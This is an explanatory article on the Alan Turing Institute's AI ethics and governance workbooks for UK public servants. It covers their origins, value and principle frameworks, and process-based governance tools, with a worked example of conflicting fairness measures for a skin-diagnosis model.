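# The Alan Turing Institute's AI Ethics and Governance in Practice workbooks

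## Where the workbooks came from and how the framework is built

AI Ethics and Governance in Practice is a training programme for public servants in the United Kingdom who build, buy or use artificial intelligence (AI). It consists of eight workbooks, free for anyone to use, and a website with the same content. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, developed the programme under David Leslie, its director of ethics and responsible innovation research. The workbooks mostly teach project teams procedure: which ethical questions to ask at each stage of the work, who should answer them, and how to record the answers.

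Governments have a particular reason to want this because, unlike a shopper who dislikes a store's recommendation software, a visa applicant cannot go elsewhere. The introductory workbook, *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), lists public-sector AI systems that categorise children as at risk, sort visa applications by the likelihood of fraud and predict who will reoffend. AI can also bring real benefits. The UK Government's *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that when the agency that oversees annual vehicle tests began to score garages by risk, its examiners' preparation time for enforcement visits fell by half.

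The workbooks grew out of *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), guidance that sorts the possible harms of AI into six groups: discrimination, loss of autonomy and recourse, outcomes that nobody can explain, invasions of privacy, weaker social bonds, and unreliable or unsafe results. Its underlying argument is that when people do something that requires intelligence, others hold them responsible for judging soundly and treating people fairly, but a program that takes over the task cannot bear that responsibility. Leslie concludes that the people who design and use the program need principles made specifically to fill this gap.

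### From one guide to eight workbooks

The work began with fieldwork at the Ministry of Justice. In 2018 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, paid for a project with the ministry to develop an ethics framework. Leslie (2024) recounted in *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice Programme* that this framework became the moral foundation of the 2019 guidance. Helen Margetts, who co-directed the institute's Public Policy Programme, later recalled that government at the time struggled to acquire technical expertise and worried about how to innovate responsibly.

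The guidance came out in June 2019, in the same week as the government's own guide to AI in the public sector. *Using AI in the public sector*, a University of Southampton news item of 13 June 2019, confirms the date. The two documents are easy to confuse. The Office for Artificial Intelligence, then the government's AI policy unit, and the Government Digital Service led work on the government's guide. Its chapter on ethics and safety summarises Leslie's guidance and refers readers to the full version for anything they mean to implement.

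Leslie promised in 2019 to release a workbook "shortly", with case studies and exercises. The release took more than four years and consisted of eight workbooks. The UK Government gave the project political backing in its ten-year *National AI Strategy*, published on 22 September 2021. Under the heading "Public sector as an exemplar", the strategy said that an update of the guidance was already under way and would include interactive workbooks. It also listed the update as the eighth of ten actions on governing AI. *AI at a Turning Point*, Queen Mary University of London's report on the launch event, later said that the strategy "mandated" the workbooks. However, the strategy's passage on the update only commits the government to working with the institute, and doesn't set a number of workbooks or require any department to use them.

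The team did the work between 2021 and 2023, with money from the Office for AI and EPSRC and help from several public bodies. On its website, the Alan Turing Institute credits its own Public Policy Programme as the exclusive supporter, which contradicts the workbooks, though the money was public in both accounts. The website's sentence appears word for word in the 2019 guidance, so it is probably left over from there.

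The launch took place on 2 November 2023 at Queen Mary University of London, on the second day of the government's international AI Safety Summit. The summit dealt with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), while the university's event was part of a fringe programme with broader concerns. The workbooks deal with much more ordinary systems, such as those a council or hospital might already have.

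The workbooks came out in two batches. Mark Say, managing editor of the trade news site UKAuthority, reported on 12 December 2023 that the first four were out and the other four were in preparation (Say (2023), in *Turing Institute produces public sector tools for ethical AI*). The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024), *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (2024) and *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) were in the first batch but also carry a later date because they reached a preprint server in March 2024, some months after their first release. The remaining four were planned for 2024, according to *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, the Embassy of Good Science's web page about the original guidance. The institute's repository dates the sixth workbook, *AI Safety in Practice* (2024) by Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, to that year but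 doesn't list a month.

The website was an afterthought. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Accessibility Statement* of 20 March 2024, the team explains that it first conceived the project as PDF files with interactive online whiteboards, and added the site later as a version that more people could use. All eight workbooks now appear there, on the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* site, as "modules". Apart from the introduction, each takes its examples from a single public service:

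| No. | Workbook | Source of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI Ethics and Governance in Practice: An Introduction | Several services |
| 2 | AI Sustainability in Practice, Part One | Urban planning |
| 3 | AI Sustainability in Practice, Part Two | Urban planning |
| 4 | AI Fairness in Practice | Healthcare |
| 5 | Responsible Data Stewardship in Practice | Policing and criminal justice |
| 6 | AI Safety in Practice | Transport |
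| 7 | AI Explainability in Practice (earlier: AI Transparency and Explainability in Practice) | Social care |
| 8 | AI Accountability in Practice | Education |

### Civil servants who teach civil servants

Each workbook has two editions, one for participants and one for facilitators, the public servants who run workshops for their colleagues. The facilitator edition has the same text plus notes on how to prepare and lead each session. The programme also calls facilitators "AI Ethics Champions".

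Participants read the first half of the text, "Key Concepts", before the workshop and work through the second half, "Activities", as a group. In the introductory workshop, a team draws its collective image of AI, thinks about public systems that might hold data on its members, maps the steps of an AI project, and returns to the drawing at the end. The case studies are fictional but resemble real public projects. Groups that lack a fact are told to make up something reasonable. This keeps the session moving, but it also means that participants practise on problems far tidier than their own.

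At the launch, co-author Cami Rincón described this as a "train the trainer" approach and counted its scalability among the programme's main strengths. The institute probably had few other options, since its website lists a current team of four. The drawback is that the approach relies heavily on the facilitator, who may have no background in either ethics or machine learning but has the annotated edition for support.

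### Technical choices as human choices

The design is based on what Leslie and colleagues call a sociotechnical view. The technical steps of an AI project are also social ones, because the people who take them have values and interests and work inside institutions. One of their examples is a model for clinical diagnosis. Before training it, the data scientists decide which features of the patients' records the model will use. Even a seemingly routine choice, such as leaving out indicators of deprivation, can change how fair the system is. A model without them could do worse for patients whose poverty affects their health, even if nobody on the team intended it.

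If this is right, an ethics review at the end of a project comes too late, since by then the team has made most of the choices that matter. The authors therefore want reflection at every stage, and they offer five prompts for it under the name CARE and Act:

- Consider the context of the project, including the norms and interests that drive the team.
- Anticipate impacts, whether or not anyone intends them.
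- Reflect on purposes, positionality and power. (Positionality is the way a team's own place in society limits what it notices.)
- Engage inclusively with other people's views.
- Act transparently and responsibly on what comes out of all this.

The prompts belong to a tradition called responsible research and innovation. The Alan Turing Institute's four-page summary, the *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* guidance brief, traces them to EPSRC's older AREA framework (anticipate, reflect, engage, act). The first prompt, on context, is an addition to those four. A team could discuss all five without leaving a record, so the workbooks rely on a separate structure for evidence that anyone can check. It has three levels, each more concrete than the last.

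### Values, principles and process

The first level consists of the four SUM Values, so named because they should support, underwrite and motivate a responsible project. The team should respect the dignity of individual persons, because people could lose control over their own lives. It should connect with others sincerely, openly and inclusively, because automation could crowd out human contact and empathy. It should care for the wellbeing of each and all, because results could be poor or hazardous. It should protect social values, justice and the public interest to guard against bias, inequality and injustice.

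Leslie drew these values from bioethics and human rights. A team uses them first to judge whether a project is ethically permissible, and then keeps considering them until the system is retired. The values are broad and can conflict, so his description of them as a source of "well-defined criteria" for that first judgement seems generous. When they do conflict, he advised teams to discuss how to weigh them. A chatbot might, for instance, give benefit claimants quicker and more accurate answers, but also remove one of the few conversations that an isolated claimant has in a week. The values of care and connect would then conflict, and two conscientious teams could decide differently.

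At the second level are the SSAFE-D Principles, six goals for the project:

- Sustainability: the team stays alert throughout to the project's effects on the real world. The word covers effects on people and society as well as on the environment.
- Safety: the system is accurate, reliable, secure and robust.
- Accountability: people are answerable for the project from start to finish, and others can audit it.
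- Fairness: the system meets at least a minimum standard of doing no discriminatory harm, and the team works to reduce bias.
- Explainability: the team can explain and justify both how it ran the project and the outcomes that the system supports.
- Data stewardship: the team assures the quality, integrity, protection and privacy of the data.

In 2019 there were only four principles, called the FAST Track Principles: fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. The two added since, safety and data stewardship, consist mostly of material the original four already covered. Leslie had treated safety as part of sustainability, so a "sustainable" system was both safe and ethical in its wider effects. He had covered data quality under fairness, along with the dataset factsheet, which is now the main tool of data stewardship. Transparency became explainability, which still covers both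 the conduct of the project and the system's results.

The revision dropped Leslie's insistence in 2019 that the four principles were not equals. In the 2019 text, accountability and transparency governed the whole project, while fairness and sustainability were the qualities designers had to answer for. The introductory workbook presents the six principles side by side, each with its own tools. This suits a course with a workbook or two for each principle, but it gives newcomers less help in seeing how the principles depend on one another. The 2019 text also warned, and teams should remember, that where a system processes personal data, fairness, accountability and transparency are legal requirements under data protection law as well as ethical goals.

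The third level is the Process-Based Governance (PBG) Framework, a template that shows which governance actions a team takes at each stage of the project. A governance action is a defined task that puts a principle into effect, such as a bias self-assessment for fairness.

The stages come from a model of the project lifecycle that Leslie developed with Christopher Burr, another of the workbook's authors. It has twelve of them, in three phases:

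| Phase | Stages |
|---|---|
| Design | Project planning; problem formulation; data extraction or procurement; data analysis |
| Development | Preprocessing and feature engineering (preparing the data and choosing the model's inputs); model selection and training; testing and validation; reporting |
| Deployment | System implementation; user training; use and monitoring; updating or deprovisioning (retirement) |

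The model is a loop, so the team goes back to training if a system loses accuracy and starts again from planning if it has to retire the system. The authors add that the stages overlap in practice. The ethical importance of some stages, such as user training, may not be obvious. Good training can help prevent an official who fears liability from following the system's recommendation against their own better judgement.

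The stages fit machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in training data, and fit best when a team trains its own model. A department that buys a finished product would know about many of these stages only through its supplier.

In the guidance brief's diagram of the lifecycle, the assessments of stakeholder impact, bias and safety each appear at three points, so that the team repeats them as the system changes. How much of this a project needs depends on its risks. In 2019, Leslie contrasted a spam filter with a system that looks for cancer in blood samples. The project team assesses the risks itself, so it has a large say in how much scrutiny it receives. The team then records its chosen actions, with names and dates, in a running document called the PBG Log.

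In 2019, "PBG Framework" meant only the third level, and Leslie called the whole structure an "ethical platform". In the introductory workbook, he and his colleagues use the name for both the third level and all three levels together, sometimes within a few pages. A department that reports adopting the PBG Framework may therefore have adopted the values, the principles and the process, or just the template and its log.

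## The fairness workbook, followed through a healthcare example

*AI Fairness in Practice*, the fourth workbook, shows how to turn a principle into a set of documents. Participants practise measuring fairness on a fictional model for general practitioners (GPs), which diagnoses 20 common skin conditions from photographs and patients' details and flags anyone who should see a specialist. In the scenario, the developers trained the model on 30,000 cases diagnosed by 25 dermatologists and made sure that it performed equally well across ethnic groups. When hospitals piloted it, however, clinicians reported that it often misdiagnosed patients with dark skin.

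Both results were correct. The model did worse for black patients with darker skin than for black patients with lighter skin, but this difference did not show in the figures for whole ethnic groups. The developers had tested for fairness conscientiously but compared the wrong groups.

### A minimum threshold

The workbook's authors don't offer a single definition of fairness, because people and legal systems disagree about what it means. They argue that most accounts still share a core: everyone has equal moral worth, so nobody should suffer discrimination. From this they derive the principle of "discriminatory non-harm", the least that any project must achieve. It covers three kinds of harm:

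- Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a characteristic such as race, sex or disability. A recruitment system that learns from a firm's past preference for white men, and then filters out everyone else, is the authors' example.
- Indirect discrimination means that a practice which looks neutral puts some group at a disadvantage. A health service might offer a diagnosis app to every patient and find that it mostly helps younger and richer people with smartphones.
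- Discriminatory harassment violates people's dignity or creates an offensive environment for them. A public-service chatbot could do this if it gave racist replies whenever a customer's name suggested a particular background.

The principle also applies to purely biomedical data, since a diagnostic model can perform poorly for a group that its training data barely included. It applies to buyers too, so a hospital that buys a model should require the vendor to show what it has done about bias.

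The definition is less exact than the word "threshold" suggests. According to one passage, teams should "prioritise" finding and reducing bias, which is a standard of effort. According to another, they should ensure that their models do not discriminate, which is a standard of results. The skin model's developers arguably met only the first standard.

### How equality law comes in

Much of this threshold is already law for public bodies. The Equality Act 2010 protects people from discrimination on nine grounds: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy or maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. It also contains the Public Sector Equality Duty (PSED), which requires public bodies to consider equality in their work. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Great Britain's equality regulator, wrote the workbook's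 section on the duty.

The EHRC explains that before an organisation goes ahead with an AI system, it must consider how the system could affect people with protected characteristics, for better or worse. It must then monitor the actual effects during and after implementation. Contractors that develop or use AI to deliver a public function have the same obligations. The organisation needs evidence to assess these effects, which it can gather from bodies that have used similar technology, case law, complaints and people who use the service. If the evidence suggests that unlawful discrimination is likely, the organisation should not use the system. If some group would merely find it harder to get a service, the organisation has to consider how to reduce the disadvantage.

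A health body with the skin model would therefore have to examine racial differences in the model's performance before launching it more widely, and could not ignore what clinicians in the pilot had reported. This is one of the few points where the workbook plainly tells a team not to proceed.

The passage just before the EHRC's section wrongly attributes to the PSED a requirement to consider how to "reduce the inequalities of outcome which result from socio-economic disadvantage". That wording comes from a separate duty in section 1 of the Act, which applied in Scotland and Wales but not in England when the workbook came out. There are good ethical reasons to count poverty, and the workbook's threshold covers socioeconomic groups as well as protected ones, but the PSED itself doesn't require an English hospital to do this.

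The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, also tested the activities and wrote a section on what fairness means in its field. Fairness in data protection means that organisations should use personal data only in ways people would reasonably expect, and without unjustified adverse effects on them.

### Six places where a system can be unfair

Neither the threshold nor the law tells a team where to look. For that, the workbook separates six kinds of fairness, each with its own way of going wrong:

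- Data fairness depends on whether the data are representative, sufficient, accurate, recent and relevant. One case concerns a system that diagnoses autism from clinical notes. Researchers had mostly studied boys when they set the diagnostic standards, clinicians became readier to diagnose boys, and the model learned to miss girls.
- Application fairness is about the purpose of the project and whether the people it affects would accept it. A chatbot that replaces a staffed medical helpline may give sound advice and still shut out older or poorer callers who struggle to use it.
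- Model design and development fairness covers the choice of what to predict and from which information. Hospital administrators wanted to offer extra care to the patients with the greatest need, and used past healthcare costs to measure need. Patients from racial minorities had faced barriers to care and so had cost less, and the model scored them as less needy than equally ill patients from the majority.
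- Metric-based fairness requires lawful and justifiable measures of how the system treats different groups. The skin model's developers had a measure, but applied it to ethnicity when the problem was skin tone.
- System implementation fairness depends on the people who use the system. One model screened patients' speech for early signs of Alzheimer's disease, and gave false alarms for people whose accents differed from those in its training data. In many of these cases GPs had reached the right conclusion from memory and concentration tests, then abandoned it in favour of the model's.
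- Ecosystem fairness concerns the institutions, markets and funding around a project. If companies design symptom-checker apps without regard for people who lack access to them, the benefits go mainly to patients who are already better off.

The costs case comes from a real algorithm, which Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). It is probably the most instructive of the six cases, because better engineering would have improved the cost predictions without making the algorithm fairer.

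*AI Fairness in Practice* warns teams against assuming that mathematics alone can make a system fair, and the cases support this warning. Ecosystem fairness is the hardest to act on. For example, a hospital analyst can notice that an app will mostly serve the well-off, but has no say over how investors fund the next one.

### Finding biases and planning what to do about them

The first two of the three governance actions for fairness are the Bias Self-Assessment, in which a team identifies the biases that could affect its project, and Bias Risk Management, in which it decides what to do about them. In practice the team produces one document for both. The idea goes back to Leslie's 2019 guidance, which included a "Discriminatory Non-Harm Self-Assessment".

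The relevant members of the project team complete the document together. They start it during project planning, using a summary report on the project, and return to it after each assessment of the system's impact on stakeholders. According to the text, they should also return to it at every stage of the lifecycle, not just at the three points in the diagram.

The team first reads a catalogue of biases, then works out which of them could arise at each stage of its project, and finally records the actions it will take. The catalogue has nearly forty entries, grouped by origin: the world, data, design, the ecosystem and human cognition. Some are familiar, such as confirmation bias, but others are easy to overlook. "Cause-effect bias", for instance, covers a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Their risk was lower because hospitals routinely sent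 them straight to intensive care, which halved it, and not because asthma protected them.

The Alan Turing Institute supplies a template with a row for each of the twelve lifecycle stages and space for the date and the team members involved. In the table below, the first row paraphrases the template's sample entry, and the other three are invented to show what the skin model's developers could have written:

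| Lifecycle stage | Bias | Category | Action to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project planning | Historical bias | World | Assess the project's impact together with affected communities |
| Data extraction or procurement | Representation bias | Data | Obtain more images of darker skin |
| Model testing and validation | Cohort bias | Design | Compare results by skin tone as well as by ethnicity |
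| User training | Decision-automation bias | Design | Train GPs to check the model's result against their own examination |

Cohort bias means relying on traditional or easily measured categories when others, or finer ones, might matter more. The developers made this mistake, so the catalogue could have helped them avoid it. But it might not have, because someone on the team still had to connect a general definition to their particular model, and with forty candidate biases it is tempting to write down only those the team had already thought of. The template also has no column for how serious a bias is, so teams would record one that causes a minor inconvenience in the same way as one that leads to a missed cancer.

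A version for a single department addresses some of these weaknesses. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023), a guide for the Department for Business and Trade, the team rates the severity of each bias, then revisits the list with stakeholders and domain experts. It must also explain why it will leave some biases unaddressed, and must publish the plan internally or externally. An optional traffic-light scheme marks a bias red while significant risk remains, which prompts the team to decide whether the project can continue with that risk. The guide warns against filling in the assessment at the end of a project as a compliance exercise, and calls its catalogue a "reflect-list" to discourage this.

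### Ways to measure fairness

The third governance action, the Fairness Position Statement, deals with measurement. To write one, a team must first choose among several definitions of a fair result, which can contradict each other. The workbook explains the definitions in words and mentions the contradictions, but it doesn't work through any numbers. A small invented example makes the contradictions easier to see.

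Suppose a model checks two groups of 1,000 patients each for a disease. 200 people are ill in group A and 100 in group B. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the people who are ill and 10% of those who are well.

| Patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged (true positives, TP) | 160 | 80 |
| Ill but not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 20 |
| Well but flagged (false positives, FP) | 80 | 90 |
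| Well and not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 720 | 810 |

The workbook lists four measures of group fairness, each of which requires some rate to be the same for both groups. With the standard formulas, they give these results:

| Measure | What has to be equal | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all patients flagged | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 24% | 17% |
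| True positive rate parity | Share of ill patients flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| Equalised odds | Share of ill patients flagged, and share of well patients flagged | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% |
| Positive predictive value parity | Share of flags that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 67% | 47% |

The same model is therefore fair by two measures and unfair by the other two. This has nothing to do with careless design. It follows from the fact that the disease is twice as common in group A. If p is the share of a group that is ill, TPR the share of ill patients flagged and FPR the share of well patients flagged, then the share of flags that are right is:

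(p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

For group A this is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%, and for group B it is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. When p differs between the groups, a model with equalised odds, meaning equal error rates, cannot also give equally reliable flags unless it detects nobody or never flags a well patient.

This distinction is easy to miss. In an example about heart disease, the Alan Turing Institute explains true positive rate parity as meaning that "the accuracy of the model for positive predictions would be equivalent" across groups. Many readers would take this to mean that a flag is equally trustworthy for everyone, but in the invented example the flags are not equally trustworthy even though the true positive rates are identical.

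Two further definitions concern individuals. "Individual fairness" requires that similar patients receive similar results. For any patients i and j, the difference between their scores should be no larger than the relevant difference between the patients: |score(i) − score(j)| ≤ d(i, j). The measure d is hard to define because somebody has to decide which differences are relevant. "Counterfactual fairness" requires that a patient would have received the same result if they had belonged to another group: result(patient, if in A) = result(patient, if in B). Nobody can observe the alternative, so the team needs a theory of what else in the patient's life would have been different.

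### What a Fairness Position Statement has to defend

The project team writes the Fairness Position Statement during design and development, after choosing its measures. The template has fields for the date, the team members, the chosen measures and the reasons for choosing them. The team has to write the statement in plain, nontechnical language and publish it so that affected people can review it. The workbook's diagram shows the statement once, but in the programme's guidance brief Leslie and colleagues place it beside the bias assessments at three points. Repeating the statement seems wiser, since the skin model's developers changed their measure after the pilot.

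A team using the invented model would first have to decide whether it is worse to flag people who are well or to miss people who are ill. In group B, more than half of the people flagged are well, and they face needless worry and further tests. In group A, an all-clear is less reliable because about 5% of the people without a flag are ill, compared with 2% in group B.

The team could try to remove one of the differences, but doing so would have drawbacks. To flag 24% of group B, it would have to flag 70 more people there, at least 50 of whom would be well, because the model has missed only 20 who are ill. To make flags in group B right 67% of the time while still detecting 80% of the ill, the team would have to cut false alarms from 90 to 40, which would require a better model. Making the current model more cautious about flagging people in group B would probably cause it to miss more ill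 people there.

If the follow-up is a cheap and harmless blood test, the team might reasonably choose equalised odds. It could write that an ill person should have the same chance of detection in either group, and that clinicians will confirm every flag before treating anyone. If the follow-up is risky surgery, the reliability of a flag matters much more, and the team could reasonably prioritise it over equalised odds.

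The figures may also be wrong. All the measures except demographic parity depend on knowing who is really ill. If doctors have been missing the disease in group B, as they missed autism in girls, the true number of ill people there could be well above 100. The model would then look fair only because it repeated the doctors' mistakes. This is an argument for at least reporting demographic parity, which does not depend on the diagnoses.

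Then the team has to say which groups it compared. It needs data on protected characteristics, which are often missing or unreliable, and it should consider combinations of them, such as ethnicity and sex. The skin model's developers solved their problem by adding images of darker skin and comparing results by skin type. A Fairness Position Statement written before the pilot would have listed ethnicity, and a dermatologist or a patients' group could have questioned the statement.

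Equality law limits the options further. The workbook's appendix of technical methods includes using separate models or different cut-off scores for each group, which can even out results. In the UK, however, treating someone less favourably because of race is direct discrimination, even if the intentions are good. *The Fairness Innovation Challenge key findings*, from a government-backed competition on bias in AI, also warns that purely technical fixes may breach equality law. The workbook advises teams to consult experts on whether a measure is lawful, which is essential for methods like these. A written rationale can be useful in cases of indirect discrimination, because an organisation may defend a practice by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

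The procedure thus ensures that named people choose a measure on a certain date and explain it in public, but it leaves the choice to them. This approach has much in its favour, because the blood test and the surgery call for different measures and a single central rule would be wrong for one of them. Christopher Burr and Michael Katell, who co-wrote the workbook, continue in this direction in *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024), which is also about justifying a system's fairness across its lifecycle.

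The freedom also has drawbacks. A team can test its model first and then adopt whichever measure the model passes. It could truthfully report that the invented model satisfies equalised odds without mentioning the 67% and 47%, because the template has no space for results or rejected alternatives. Two hospitals could buy the same product and hold it to different standards. Inexperienced teams may also not know how to choose a measure. *The Fairness Innovation Challenge key findings* reports that organisations lack guidance on selecting suitable measures. The workshop gives participants only 30 minutes to discuss the skin model, pick a measure and fill in the statement, and their instructions are to choose according to "their moral positioning within their technical capacities".

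A central body could reduce these problems without taking the decision away from teams. It could recommend a default measure for common uses, such as screening, and ask teams to explain any departure from it. It could also require them to publish the results for all four group measures, whichever one they prefer. This would take very little extra work, because teams can calculate all four from the same four counts of patients.

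## What the other workbooks ask a project team to do

A team starts its bias assessment from a summary report that it produces using the two sustainability workbooks. The governance actions in these two begin earlier than those in the other workbooks, because a team must know who its system could affect before it can judge whether the system is fair, safe or easy to explain.

### Sustainability: a council looks for building sites

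In the Alan Turing Institute's case study, participants act as the planning authority of a borough with a housing crisis. The council wants 10,000 new homes in ten years, half of them affordable. Reviewing the sites that developers, landowners and estate agents put forward can currently take its planners ten months, and they then spend up to three months on each planning application. The council suggests a machine learning model that would classify every site in the area as suitable or unsuitable for housing. Planners would still check the suitable sites and consult the public on them for three months, but neighbours would no longer be consulted separately on individual applications. Approving an application would then take two weeks.

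The team begins with the Stakeholder Engagement Process, which has three steps:

1. Scope the project and analyse its stakeholders. The team describes the system and its data, lists the people it could affect, uses the SUM Values to think through the effects, and judges who has most at stake.
2. Reflect on positionality. Team members compare their own backgrounds with those of the people affected and ask whose viewpoints are missing.
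3. Choose an objective and a method for involving stakeholders.

The team writes up the results in a Project Summary Report. The team does the first round alone, using internal documents and desk research. In the workshop, participants practise on short profiles of residents. Hayley lives in an overcrowded flat with her family of five and needs a home near a specialist school for her autistic son. The model could shorten her wait, but it could also pick sites far from one. Ali, who is 17, helps run a community garden and worries about construction on green spaces.

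The objective in the third step is one of four levels of involvement:

| Level | What stakeholders can do | Example of a method |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Learn about decisions | Newsletter |
| Consult | Give views on topics that the team has chosen | Online survey |
| Partner | Help to choose the topics and share in decisions | Focus group |
| Empower | Gather evidence and make decisions themselves | Citizens' jury of 12 to 24 people, over two to seven days |

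The proportionate level depends on risk and on the team's own blind spots. A team can do less if its system is not safety-critical, does not directly affect people's lives and uses no sensitive social or demographic data. It needs more help from the people affected if it has little in common with them. The team assesses both before it considers money, deadlines and practical needs such as childcare for participants. If these practical limits rule out the level it wanted, it has to record how it balanced the competing considerations.

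The weakness of this method is that a team has to estimate the size of its own blind spots. In the exercise, the council guards against this: if participants recommend only informing or consulting residents, it overrules them and tells them to work with residents as partners. A real team has this safeguard only if its managers provide it.

The second governance action is the Stakeholder Impact Assessment (SIA), for which the Alan Turing Institute supplies a template in three parts:

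- In the design phase, the team asks whether AI is the right solution at all, whether the outcome that the model will predict is a fair translation of the project's goal, and how the system could affect individuals, society and the environment. It adds questions specific to the sector.
- In the development phase, once it has tested the model, the team checks whether the first assessment still holds. It also sets dates for a public consultation and the next assessment.
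- In the deployment phase, the team looks for unintended harm and for changes in the population that the model no longer fits. It repeats this part for as long as the system runs.

The team decides how often to repeat the assessment, in proportion to the system's possible impact. It also has to watch for changes between assessments, which it could otherwise miss for months. In children's social care, for example, a model may have learned that children who have been in contact with social services before are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect. If those services improve, past contact becomes a weaker sign of danger, and the model will probably overestimate the risk to these children.

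The SIA doesn't replace the equality impact assessment or the data protection impact assessment, which the law requires when the use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. It covers more ground than either, including the loss of human contact and the effects on future generations, so it is long. The design phase alone has more than twenty general questions, and one, about discriminatory harassment, appears twice in identical words. The repeat is probably there in place of a question about indirect discrimination, so a team that copies the template should add one.

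### Data stewardship: a face in the crowd

The workbook on policing and criminal justice is illustrated with a crowd and a close-up of one person singled out by a facial recognition system. The police have no reason to suspect most people in a crowd like this, so it matters where the reference photographs came from and what happens to everyone else's images.

The governance action here is to write and maintain a Data Factsheet. Leslie, who introduced the idea in 2019, wanted it to record the data's origin, processing, storage and security, along with the team's judgements of its quality. The team can take its first entries from the Project Summary Report, which already lists the datasets it will use and records whether any came from a supplier or were originally collected for another purpose. The team then discusses the data with colleagues and stakeholders and updates the factsheet as the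 project goes on. The factsheet appears at four points in the guidance brief's lifecycle diagram, one more than the bias and safety assessments.

For a facial recognition system, a police team could ask questions like these, which are an illustration:

| Aspect of the data | Question |
|---|---|
| Origin | Did the force take the reference photographs itself, and for what purpose? |
| Quality | Does it have enough clear and recent photographs of every group that the system will encounter? |
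| Integrity | Does each photograph still carry the right name, and who has edited the records? |
| Protection | Who can open or copy the photographs and the camera footage? |
| Privacy | How soon does the force delete images of passers-by who match nobody? |

A team can record a problem in the factsheet without resolving it. For example, it might accurately record that the reference photographs include people who were arrested but never convicted. The force still has to decide, with its lawyers and through the SIA, whether to use those photographs, so somebody has to copy the entry into the SIA.

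### Safety: traffic lights that have to work in fog

The Alan Turing Institute illustrates the safety workbook with an AI system that controls the traffic lights at a junction. For such a system, the four safety objectives would mean roughly the following:

- Accuracy, or performance: it counts waiting vehicles and pedestrians correctly.
- Reliability: it behaves as its engineers intended, every day.
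- Security: outsiders cannot change the signals or steal the footage.
- Robustness: it copes with fog, roadworks or a broken camera.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. For instance, if the engineers tested the cameras only in good weather, the results could show high accuracy even if the system had poor robustness.

The governance action is called Safety Self-Assessment and Risk Management. The relevant team members compare their design and testing with the four objectives, identify what could go wrong, and decide how to reduce each risk. In 2019, Leslie told teams to log these assessments in a single running document so that they could review and revise earlier judgements.

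The team still has to decide how much error it can accept, and averages can mislead it. A system that detects 99.9% of pedestrians would still miss five a day at a crossing that 5,000 people use daily. The harm depends on what the lights do after a miss. If pedestrians get a green signal at fixed intervals anyway, they wait longer. If the system shortens the crossing time because it detects nobody on the road, a slow walker could be in danger. The second design needs a much stricter limit on errors, and the engineers who chose it are not the best people to set that limit on their own.

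### Explainability: what to tell a family

The explainability workbook centers on what a team needs to explain and to whom. Its illustration shows a care worker visiting a family. If the visit followed a high risk score from a council's model, an auditor would want to know how the council ran the project, including how it tested the model and who approved it. The mother would want to know why the model gave her family that score, which even a thorough description of the testing would not explain.

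Explainability Assurance Management is the governance action that prepares a team for both. Its method goes back to the ICO and Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022), guidance that the institute wrote with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It has six tasks:

1. Choose the kinds of explanation that matter most in the setting.
2. Collect and prepare the data with later explanations in mind.
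3. Build the system so that the team can extract the information it will need.
4. Translate the system's reasoning into reasons that people can understand and use.
5. Prepare the staff who will work with the system.
6. Decide how to build and present the explanation.

By the end, the team should have a written account of what it will explain, to whom and in what form. The order of the tasks is important because good wording in the sixth won't make up for picking a model whose workings nobody can interpret. *Explaining AI in practice*, the second part of the ICO and Alan Turing Institute's guidance, describes supplementary tools for such "black box" models. It sets out good practice and isn't a statutory code.

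Social care is a hard test for this method. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021), an earlier workbook from the institute, covers machine learning in children's social care. According to the institute, researchers have found that a parent's own time in foster care predicts abuse or neglect. A council whose model used this fact might have to tell a mother that her score was higher because she grew up in care. She would understand the reason but couldn't change it, though she could point out a mistake in the record or object to the use of her childhood at all. A team that drafts this explanation early, while it can still remove the information from the model, may decide that it doesn't want to give anyone that explanation.

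### Accountability: who answers for the dashboard

The last workbook takes its examples from education. One is a teacher's screen on a learning platform, which shows 23 of 28 students as "engaging" and an average score of 59%. One of the other five might be working on paper and another might have a broken laptop, but a teacher could easily conclude that none of the five is paying attention. If a parent complains, someone has to answer for the system's assessment, and an outsider has to be able to find out how the system produced it.

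In a parallel online course, the Alan Turing Institute calls these two requirements answerability and auditability. Answerability requires people to be responsible at every stage of design and use, and auditability requires records that others can review. To meet both requirements, according to the course, a team needs professional and institutional transparency, a clear PBG Framework, and a log of activity under that framework.

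This log, the PBG Log, brings all the other governance actions together. Leslie and colleagues specify four things that it documents: the governance actions for the project, the team members and roles involved in each, the timeframes for follow-up and monitoring, and the protocols for logging activity. A logging protocol is a rule about what people record and where they keep it. The entries below are an invented illustration for the learning platform:

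| Governance action | People and roles | Timing | Logging protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder Impact Assessment | Product manager (leads), head teacher, two parents, two students | At problem formulation, after testing, then every term | Save each version with a date; never overwrite an earlier one |
| Data Factsheet | Data engineer (writes), data protection officer (checks) | When data first arrive, then whenever a source changes | Note who made each change, and why |
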